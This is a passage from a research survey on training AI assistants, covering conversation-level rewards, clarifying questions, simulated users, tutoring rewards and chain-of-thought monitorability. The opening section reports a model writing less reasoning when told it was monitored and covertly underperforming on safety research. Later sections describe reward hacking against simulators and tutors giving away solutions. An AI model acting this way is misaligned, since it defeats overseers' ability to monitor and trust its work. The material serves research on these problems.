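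OpenAI adopted this caution in guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how graders accidentally read the reasoning in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

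However, reasoning can become unreadable even when it isn't graded. Kirchner and colleagues' model trained only for correctness became largely unintelligible, although nobody had rewarded or penalised its style. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor, but the company's later results are worse. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that monitorability has declined substantially compared with earlier models. In one test, telling the model that its reasoning was being monitored led it to write less reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version's reasoning was even less dependable in some tests.

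Part of the decline comes from reasoning that models never write down. According to the Russian business outlet Инк, an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that they increasingly solve hard tasks without detailed intermediate steps. The study attributes the loss of transparency partly to model design, training methods and efforts to save computing power. It adds that a model's ability to alter its reasoning does not prove that it intends to deceive, since in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

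This trend strengthens the objection to translators. If the solver writes down only its answer, a translator has no reasoning to rewrite and must produce its own argument. For a mathematics problem, that argument may still be a valid proof. But it can't reveal a motive the solver never recorded. This already limits audits. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who found that the model did weaker work on safety research, usually without any obvious decision to do so in its reasoning.

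Developers can get more readable reasoning without rewarding it by having a smaller model reason for longer. OpenAI found that such a model can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing power to reach the same result, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring how well monitors can detect mistakes and unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. As long as these measurements aren't part of the reward, developers can use them to decide whether to continue a training run without teaching the model to score better on them.

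## Rewarding the whole conversation with a person

Even a correct, well-explained answer is of little use if it is based on a misunderstanding of the request. People leave out details that seem obvious to them, and often they haven't yet decided what they want. Clarifying questions could help, but training on preference scores for single replies does little to encourage them.

Suppose a website's owner writes, "Stop people from signing up with odd usernames." An AI system could reply with a complete function that permits only unaccented letters and digits, or it could ask which symbols and accents to permit. Raters who see only these two replies will probably choose the function because it looks finished. If the owner wants to permit "René" and "o'connell", a test reward gives both replies 0, since the function rejects those names and the question contains no code. Neither the preference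 reward nor the test reward favours the question, although asking it would get the owner a usable function sooner.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, score a reply by simulating what happens after it:

1. Training starts from a conversation that ends with a message from the user. The user has a goal, such as a particular article or a working program, that the assistant can't see.
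2. The assistant writes several candidate replies.
3. After each candidate, a simulated user (a language model that plays the person) continues the conversation with the assistant. The simulated user, GPT-4o-mini, knows the goal, but its prompt tells it to be vague at first, to save effort and to make occasional mistakes. The researchers ran three continuations per candidate, each with at most two more exchanges.
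4. A scoring function rates each continued conversation as a whole. The average over the continuations is the candidate's multiturn-aware reward.
5. Fine-tuning makes the candidates with high rewards more likely.

For a conversation t and a goal g, the score is

R(t, g) = task(t, g) − min(λ × tokens(t), 1) + interactivity(t).

The task result measures how well the final product meets the goal, for example by the share of tests the code passes. The middle term is a penalty for the user's effort, based on how much text they have to read and write, and it can't exceed 1. The penalty per token, λ, is 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents, which are longer. A judge model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

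The two replies to the website's owner might score as follows with λ = 0.0005. Suppose each version of the function takes 300 tokens, the question takes 40, each message from the owner takes 30, and the immediate answer needs three corrections. The interactivity ratings are made up.

| | Answer at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| What follows the request | Four versions of the function, three corrections | One question, one reply, one function |
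| Tokens | 1,290 | 370 |
| Task result | 1 | 1 |
| Cost to the user | −0.645 | −0.185 |
| Interactivity | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Reward | 0.655 | 1.515 |

Both conversations end with the right function, but asking first earns more than twice the reward. The gap would be wider under the researchers' limit of two further exchanges, because the simulation would stop after the second correction, while the function was still wrong. The immediate answer would then get no credit for the task and a total reward of −0.18. The limit saves computing power, but a question also gets no credit for a benefit that appears only after several more exchanges.

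Wu and colleagues compared several rewards on a similar case. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python language-processing library. The untrained model assumed the user also wanted to convert the text to lower case and drop common words. CollabLLM, the trained model, asked about such choices first, and its final program passed all the tests. A judge that rated only the helpfulness of the immediate reply preferred the untrained model's answer, while the multiturn-aware reward strongly favoured CollabLLM's question.

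### What CollabLLM gained

The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, in which a simulated user wanted to reproduce an article from the website Medium, solve a programming problem, or solve a hard mathematics problem. They compared these versions with the same model before this training, and with a "proactive" version whose prompt told it to ask clarifying questions.

The table includes the version trained with online direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. "Online" means that the model kept generating new conversations during training. BLEU measures how much of a document's wording matches the target article.

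| Model | Documents: BLEU | Code: tests passed | Mathematics: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM (online DPO) | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative to the prompted model and corresponds to gains of 1.8 to 4 points. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on documents, but training had rewarded it, and the judge was instructed to give the top grade only to assistants that ask all the relevant questions.

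Some of the improvement may also have come from imitating a stronger model, because GPT-4o wrote the replies in the initial training data. A comparison of rewards on the document task is better evidence that looking ahead helps. Models trained on the multiturn-aware reward did better than models trained on a reward for the immediate reply, even when the immediate reward included interactivity and the burden on the user.

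The researchers then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight exchanges, without knowing which it was. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. People also spent 15.6% less time with it than with the prompted model, so merely telling a model to ask questions seems to have slowed them down. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over".

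This is direct evidence that people benefited when writing, but nobody in the study used CollabLLM for code or mathematics. Because everyone had to complete eight exchanges, the study provides little evidence on whether a good question lets people finish in fewer. People rated their own documents, so a pleasant conversation may have made them seem better.

### Dividing credit among the replies

When a conversation of five replies ends well, you can't tell from the final score which replies helped. If GRPO receives only that score, it gives all five the same advantage, including a rambling reply that nearly sent the conversation off course. CollabLLM computes a separate reward for each reply, but this requires simulating several continuations of the conversation for each one.

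Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, estimate each reply's contribution without the extra conversations. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model as a scorer alongside the assistant. For every token in a reply, it compares the probability that the scorer gives the token with the probability from a fixed reference model:

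reply's score = the sum over its tokens of β × ln(scorer's probability / reference model's probability),

where β sets the scale. Adding up the replies' scores gives a score for the conversation, and training adjusts the scorer so that successful conversations score high and unsuccessful ones low. Replies of a kind that often leads to success become more probable under the scorer, so their scores rise. Nobody has to label individual replies.

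Earlier methods used the score of each token as a reward. Those scores fluctuated widely during training, while the totals for whole replies settled quickly. However, the relation between the totals and the real outcome kept changing scale, so a normalised version, Norm-ITPO, uses the totals only to divide up the real outcome:

reply k's reward = outcome × e^(s_k/η) / (the sum of e^(s_j/η) over all replies j).

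Here s_k is reply k's score, and η controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. Suppose three replies score 2, 1 and 0, η is 1 and the conversation's outcome is 0.8. The replies then receive about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η would give nearly all the credit to the highest-scoring reply, and a very large one would split it equally.

Wang, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with simulated users on three tasks. In mathematics tutoring, a simulated student reveals a problem bit by bit. In document writing, the simulated user's goal is to reproduce a target article. In medical recommendation, a simulated patient describes symptoms, and a judge model scores the diagnosis and advice. The table includes results for GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group.

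| Training | Tutoring: correct answers | Documents: BLEU | Medical: judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8% | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| GRPO, same reward for every reply | 26.4% | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| GRPO with Norm-ITPO | 31.1% | 42.8 | 71.7 |
| RLOO, same reward for every reply | 29.1% | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| RLOO with Norm-ITPO | 32.5% | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO improved all six results by 3 to 7 points. A simpler alternative, in which a judge model divided the credit, came close in some cases. With GRPO, it reached 30.6% on tutoring and 42.5 on documents, though only 63.1 on the medical task. The gain on documents also came with longer output. After subtracting a penalty for length, Norm-ITPO beat ordinary GRPO on that task by only 1.6%.

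To check the scores, three experts picked the best and worst replies in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's scores matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 16 expected by chance, so the scorer had learned something that people recognise as quality. But no real users took part in the training or the main tests, and "tutoring" here means getting the right answer to the student's problem, so training a model to help students learn would need a different reward.

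### Asking questions about code

Misunderstandings are common in programming too, as the engineers' complaints in the Qwen Team's analysis showed. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent has to find out what its collaborator wants.

In the programming half of ColBench, the agent receives a short description of a Python function, without details such as how to treat unusual inputs. It can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated collaborator, who sees the reference code and answers questions in plain language. The reward is 1 if the agent's code passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. In the other half, the agent designs a web page. The collaborator compares each draft with a reference page and describes the differences, and the reward is the final version's visual similarity to the reference.

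Conversation raised success rates even without training. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a correct function for 6.9% of tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could ask questions first. GPT-4o's rate rose from 16.2% to 40.4%.

The SWEET-RL training method relies on a critic that has access to the reference code. If the reference function returns an empty list when a file is missing, the critic can rate "What should happen if the file doesn't exist?" as a useful question before the conversation ends. The agent doesn't have access to the reference code, so it still has to learn to ask such questions.

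The critic learns from pairs of conversations about the same task, using the Bradley–Terry method to score replies in the more successful conversation higher. Then, at each turn, the agent writes 16 possible messages, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the agent to prefer the top half to the bottom half. Both stages start from conversations already collected, so they need no new exchanges with a collaborator.

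| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming tasks solved | Web pages closer to the reference than GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% | 38.6% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% | 42.8% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% | 48.2% |

Without access to the reference code, the same method solved only 31.2% of the programming tasks, less than ordinary DPO. An untrained judge model was a weaker guide even with that access, because the length and format of a message skewed its judgment of whether the message would help.

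Zhou, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated collaborator in ColBench can consult finished code about any detail, while a real person may have only a general idea of the product. An agent might therefore learn to extract that code piece by piece, with questions a person couldn't answer. ColBench's functions are also at most 50 lines long, much smaller than the codebases in SWE-bench.

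Newer work addresses unclear requests in software engineering more generally. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one such project, *Ambig-SWE* (2026), which concerns agents that interact with a user when a task is underspecified.

### When the other person is wrong

ColBench's collaborator bases its answers on the correct solution, but people sometimes give bad advice. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, train agents to weigh a partner's suggestions instead of simply adopting or ignoring them. They prove that agents trained with standard methods are generally not optimal when a partner intervenes, unless the interventions hardly matter or the reward already accounts for their effect perfectly.

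One of the test tasks uses four cards showing U, S, 8 and 9. The group has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is U and 9. The rule permits anything on the back of an even number, so turning over the 8 doesn't help, even though a partner who suggests it sounds sensible.

Their method adds a penalty to the usual task reward. It computes each response's probability under the normal prompt and under the same prompt with an added statement that the partner's suggestion will not improve performance. The penalty grows with the difference between the two. The agent therefore gains from following a suggestion only if doing so improves the task result enough to outweigh the penalty.

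With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agents scored 0.88 on the card task, compared with 0.82 for DPO and 0.81 for PPO. On a task about deducing the weights of blocks, they scored 14.1, compared with 9.6 for DPO, the next best method. Agents trained with a weak penalty couldn't tell good suggestions from bad, while a strong penalty made them too reluctant to change their minds.

All the partners were models, and both tasks have objectively correct answers. An assistant working for a person must also distinguish the person's decisions from their factual claims. If a website's owner says that apostrophes are allowed, the assistant should accept it, because the owner decides the rules. But it should check the owner's claim that `$` matches only at the very end of a name, which is false in Python. A penalty on every kind of influence could make the assistant resist both statements.

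### What a question costs

An assistant can also ask for clarification too often. Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM only on code, then tested it on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and unambiguous questions about passages of text. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before this training, but also on 27.7% of the unambiguous ones, up from 9.6%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how often requests are unclear. If 10 of 100 requests are ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask roughly 5 useful questions and 25 needless ones, while the untrained model would ask roughly 2 useful and 9 needless ones.

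Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how heavily the reward penalizes taking up the person's time. In the username example, the penalty for answering immediately is 0.15 if the answer is right and 0.645 if it needs three corrections, while the penalty for asking first is 0.185. Leaving interactivity aside, the assistant should answer at once only if it is more than 93% sure of its guess. But suppose the owner has to consult a colleague about the rules, and this effort should add 0.2 to the penalty if the assistant asks or guesses wrong. The threshold then falls to about 66%. CollabLLM's formula can't make this adjustment because the penalty for a short question is small however hard the question is to answer.

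The interactivity rating can also reward needless questions. With the ratings in the worked example, asking first would receive a reward of 1.515 and a correct immediate answer only 1.15, even if the assistant were certain. A good judge would presumably rate a needless question lower, but the reward then depends on the judge noticing that it was needless.

The projects penalize length very differently. In CollabLLM's code and mathematics tasks, 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) carry a penalty of 0.5, half the value of a perfect solution. The penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. Even after training, the assistant wrote more than that in the average mathematics conversation, so the penalty may often have had no effect on how much more it wrote.

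Wang, Chen and colleagues penalize only the assistant's text for length. They state a penalty of 0.005 per 1,000 tokens, but their results fit a penalty of 0.05, which is a tenth of CollabLLM's. ColBench's programming tasks don't penalize messages until the agent reaches the ten-round limit, so an agent that solves a task after nine trivial questions gets the same reward as one that needed a single good question.

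None of these penalties for asking a question is based on measurements of how much people mind being interrupted. A developer could estimate a penalty by recording how long people take to answer different kinds of question and how often they give up. It would also have to vary with how available the person is, because someone watching the conversation can answer in seconds, while someone who left an agent to work overnight may return to find that it stopped at the first question.

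### How simulated users differ from people

When a simulated user patiently answers every question, it is harder to detect that an agent asks too many. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested how realistic simulated users are using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same throughout. The table compares people with one common choice of simulator.

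| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, while people often waited for the agent to ask. People were more likely to complain when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people, but it did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. An assistant trained with simulated customers like these would get little practice at finding missing information or dealing with annoyance.

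The researchers tried to make one simulator more realistic by describing these differences in its prompt. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic either.

The end of the conversation is also hard to score. τ-bench checks whether the shop's or airline's database is in the expected final state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. These results have limits, because the people were playing assigned roles and known faults in the benchmark may explain some of the disagreement. But a reward based on this check would often differ from the customer's own judgment.

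*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users and found a large gap in coding and writing too. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary habits was a first step towards closing it.

### What an unrealistic user teaches the assistant

These differences matter for training only if they make the resulting assistant worse. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a person, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots.

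In the main test, 283 people each wrote a document over at least five exchanges. At every exchange, they saw replies from two of the assistants side by side and chose one to continue with.

| Comparison | Share of choices won (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Trained with the prompted simulator, against untrained | 50.6% (46.5–54.9%) |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% (54.3–61.8%) |
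| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the prompted one | 57.3% (53.4–61.1%) |

Training with the prompted simulator had no detectable benefit for people, although it raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. When Suh and colleagues paired this assistant with the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the prompted one, which it had not trained with. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator had apparently learned habits that worked mainly with that kind of user. Testing an assistant with a simulator it was not trained with is therefore an easy way to detect this sort of reward hacking.

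Using a larger model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but did not significantly help the prompted one. Real opening messages and varied personalities did help the prompted simulator, but not enough to match the fine-tuned one.

This result doesn't overturn the CollabLLM study, in which training with a prompted simulator raised people's satisfaction. Suh and colleagues used a smaller model and a reward based only on judges' ratings, with no separate score for the task result or penalty for the user's time. Their participants also chose between single replies, so the test measured something close to a preference score at each exchange. The CollabLLM study measured time and satisfaction over a whole conversation, which is closer to what its reward was meant to improve.

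A simulator fine-tuned on real messages may imitate casual chatbot users well but still be a poor stand-in for a customer with a specific booking to change. One such simulator, UserLM-8B, scored 62.0 for similarity to people in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' customer-service tasks, well below the best prompted model's 76.0. They attribute the low score to its difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions.

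Both user studies covered only writing, so they provide no evidence of how people fare with coding assistants. On Suh and colleagues' benchmark of real requests, the more realistic simulator made no significant difference to coding or mathematics. Suh and colleagues suggest that success on these tasks depends mostly on problem-solving ability. But the benchmark tested only the last reply in an existing conversation, so it couldn't show whether an earlier question would have spared a programmer later corrections.

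## Training an assistant to guide a person who does the work

Rewards for whole conversations mostly score the finished document, program or diagnosis, regardless of whether the person could have produced any of it. That is fine for someone who only wants the result, but a newcomer who wants to learn to contribute to Django needs an assistant trained with a reward that depends on what the newcomer can do.

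### Choices in designing the environment

Suppose the newcomer sets out to fix the username bug. If the assistant may edit the files, its easiest way to earn a reward for passing the tests is to write the patch itself. A developer training the assistant can therefore let only the newcomer edit. The assistant can still dictate the answer ("replace `$` with `\Z` in both validators"), so the developer also has to decide whether doing so leaves the reward unchanged, reduces it or eliminates it.

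The developer must then decide when to measure success and on which task. Running Django's tests on the patch shows whether the newcomer and the assistant can fix this bug together. To find out what the newcomer has learned, the developer could ask them to fix a similar bug in another validator without the assistant. That test takes more work, and in a training run the newcomer has to be a simulated user, which may not learn as people do.

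### What people learn when an assistant can write the code

The case for the later test rests on a randomised experiment in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions.

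Afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI, covering Trio's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 points is about 15% of the marks available. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, but it did help people finish. All 26 people who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time. Grading only on task completion would therefore have favoured the assistant, despite the lower quiz scores.

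The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. People without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with it, and Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors taught the first group how the library works. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately.

From screen recordings, the researchers sorted most of the people with the assistant into six groups.

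| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

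The table doesn't establish which way of using the assistant works best. The study randomly assigned whether people had the assistant, but they chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious to begin with. The groups in the table are also very small.

Even that comparison covers about an hour with one library, and the quiz followed immediately. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to study Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more, because they require less from the person than a chat assistant does. The experiment tested neither coding agents nor an assistant trained to teach.

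### Paying a tutor for the student's success

Researchers have trained such assistants for school mathematics, where it is easy to check whether a student can solve a problem. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the tutor and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a simulated student. They chose problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time on its own. Training worked as follows:

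1. The tutor and the student discuss a problem for up to 16 turns. Half the time, the student starts with its own attempt.
2. The student then answers the problem several times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct answers is the solve rate.
3. A judge model reads the conversation and checks whether the tutor revealed the solution and whether it gave suitable help. It makes each check twice and accepts the conversation only if all four verdicts are favourable.
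4. GRPO compares the rewards of eight conversations about the same problem.

The reward is

reward = solve rate − λ × rejected,

where rejected is 1 if any verdict was unfavourable and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the student solves a problem 90% of the time after the tutor tells it the answer and 55% of the time after a good hint. The hint earns the tutor more reward only if the penalty λ is above 0.35. If the judge notices only 70% of the answers the tutor gives away, the average penalty falls to 0.7λ, so λ has to be above 0.5. The right penalty therefore depends on how much telling helps this student and how reliably the judge notices it.

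The table shows results for 500 new problems, with a different judge model deciding whether the tutor had given away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
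| Trained with λ = 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash (a commercial tutoring model) | 4.3 points | 0.9% |

Training without a penalty for giving away the solution tripled how often the tutor did so. Tutors trained with a low penalty also learned to break the work into fragments such as "2+3=?", which leave the student almost nothing to think about. LearnLM, by contrast, hardly ever revealed a solution, but the student could solve few more problems afterwards than before. Education researchers call the problem of how much help to give the assistance dilemma, because a student can get stuck with too little and avoid the thinking with too much.

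However, the solve rate is a poor measure of learning, because the student retakes the same problem while it can still see what the tutor said. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of learning would come later and use different problems. They also note that they trained with only one simulated student and did not test the tutors with real students.

### Hiding the tutor's words before the test

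Some of the same researchers later changed the test in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026). They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a variant of each problem, with new numbers or a new story but the same solution method. After the conversation, the student attempted the variant 16 times. It could see what it had written itself, but a placeholder replaced everything the tutor had written.

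The reward starts from the student's gain. If the student solves the variant 40% of the time before the conversation and 70% afterwards, the gain is

(0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5,

or half of the possible improvement. Dividing by the room for improvement stops easy problems from counting for less than hard ones. The tutor gets this gain, with a discount for long messages and long private reasoning, only if the conversation passes two gates. Everything the tutor stated must be correct, and it must not have handed over the solution, either outright or by reducing the remaining work to something trivial. A conversation that fails either gate gets a fixed penalty.

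Under the new test, the student can no longer see an answer that the tutor gave away. To check whether this makes the second gate unnecessary, Macina and colleagues removed one part of the design at a time and trained a tutor with 4 billion parameters. A win in the last column means that a reward model for teaching quality scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Training | Gain on new problems | Conversations that handed over the solution | Wins against human teachers |
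|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| With the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| With the original problem as the test | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

(The 13% is unreliable, because many of that tutor's conversations were cut short.)

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, and the student did almost as well. Once the tutor has spelled out the steps, the student can repeat them in its own message, which the test doesn't mask. The student's later score is about the same whether it copies the steps or works them out. Training no longer rewards telling more than teaching, but it doesn't discourage telling, because the rewards are about equal.

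This shows a limit of the simulated student that no gate can fix. Its weights never change, so it doesn't learn in the ordinary sense and only has more useful text to read. For people, copying something and working it out are probably very different. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who typed out the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it. In the simulation, tutors that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the student's own attempts.

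The largest trained tutor, with 27 billion parameters, changed how it taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% of its teaching moves to 21.8%, though the reward did not explicitly include them, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. But the tutor stopped setting independent work. A good teacher gradually withdraws help over several problems, and an episode that covers only one problem never rewards this. An environment with a sequence of problems and a final test might, though each reward would take more time and compute to calculate.

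A developer with access to a stronger model may not need this training. The largest tutor gave away solutions in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, without this training, did so in 5%. On another benchmark, the trained tutor was the best overall when every model had a plain prompt. When the prompt described good tutoring, leading models were better than the trained tutor at avoiding excessive help and pushing students to reason carefully. But the trained tutor teaches this way without the detailed prompt and with far less private reasoning, so students wait less.

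The ablation used one training run for each version, and no real students took part. Other projects have tried to make the simulated student more realistic. In a chess experiment, *StudentSim* (2026) rewarded a tutor according to the quality of the move that a trained student simulator chose after reading the tutor's explanation. When people rated or used the resulting tutor, it did better than a tutor trained without reinforcement learning and one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. That fits Suh and colleagues' finding that the realism of a simulated user affects how well the trained assistant works with people. *PEARL* (2026) lets the developer set a simulated student's knowledge and ability, and rewards the tutor for correctness, teaching method and emotional support over the whole conversation. Human evaluators in blind comparisons favoured its tutor over other open tutoring systems,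 but they judged the tutor's quality and did not measure what students learned from it.

### Empowerment

A tutoring environment needs a known answer and a later test. Someone writing their own program has neither, and may not have told the assistant what the program is for. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) propose training the assistant to increase the person's empowerment, which is the influence their actions have on future outcomes. This objective doesn't require the assistant to know the person's goal. An assistant that increases empowerment should do the routine work and hand control back when the person's choices matter.

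The formal measure is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. If a programmer has only one sensible next word, seeing it reveals nothing about how the program will turn out, and the influence is 0 bits. If there are two equally likely words that lead to different programs, it is 1 bit. With four, it is 2 bits. Write a for the programmer's next action, f for the future text and s for the text so far. Then

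I(a; f | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | f, s) ≤ H(a | s),

where H is entropy, or average unpredictability. The influence of an action can never be greater than its unpredictability. Predictable text is therefore text that the programmer gains no influence by writing, and the assistant may as well write it.

The training method, called Empower, turns this into a rule for choosing examples:

1. Take a finished program and cut it at a random point.
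2. Have a language model read the text before the cut and estimate how probable the rest is, one token at a time. The model doesn't see the problem that the program solves.
3. Multiply the probabilities together as the text goes on, and stop before the product falls below a threshold of 2^(−η).
4. Fine-tune the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

The assistant learns from text that the program's author wrote, so no one has to accept or reject a suggestion. The method is supervised fine-tuning on selected examples rather than reinforcement learning, so the assistant has no reward to game during training.

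### Where the assistant stops writing

Suppose a programmer is writing the `check_name` function from earlier and has typed `for character in`. The program in the training data continues with a check against a list of permitted characters. The probabilities in this example are made up.

| Next piece of code | Its probability | Running product | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
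| `:` | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| `if` | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| `character` | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| `not in` | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| `ALLOWED` | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.33 |

Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32 in their simulations, which corresponds to a product of about 0.80. With that setting, the training example would end after `if character`. That is a good place to stop because the programmer now has to decide whether to permit a list of characters or forbid one.

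In the study with people, however, the researchers set η to 4, which lets the product fall to about 0.06. At that setting, the example would continue past `not in ALLOWED`, and the assistant would learn to make the decision itself. They chose this looser threshold because people in a pilot study tended to prefer it. Participants therefore used an assistant that hands back control later than the one in the simulations, but still earlier than an ordinary code-completion model.

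### What Empower achieved

In the simulations, Gemma-3-27B played the programmer. It could accept or reject each suggestion before writing a few tokens of its own, and the researchers tested whether the finished programs solved 554 competition problems. Empower led to more correct programs than untrained assistants or assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, Empower more than doubled the success rate of the strongest alternative. Across assistants, the improvement over a fine-tuned alternative averaged 192%, or nearly three times as many solved problems.

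Gemma wrote the programs in the training data and later played the programmer, so the assistants had learned to predict the model they were helping. This overlap can't explain Empower's advantage over the other fine-tuned assistants, which trained on the same programs. Empower also produced more correct programs when Llama-3.3-70B played the programmer.

For comparison, Ellis and colleagues scored each correct program by the effort it took:

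score = correct × 0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written).

A correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer reads 1,000 tokens of suggestions and writes 200, but 0.67 if there are 3,000 tokens to read. Empower had the best scores on this measure too. The weights are guesses about how tiring it is to read and write code, but the formula includes the programmer's effort, which a test reward leaves out.

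The user study compared Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower to the same model without this training, which was limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Each of the 18 participants worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes with each assistant, in random order. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, 20-token limit |
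|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Gave more relevant suggestions | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
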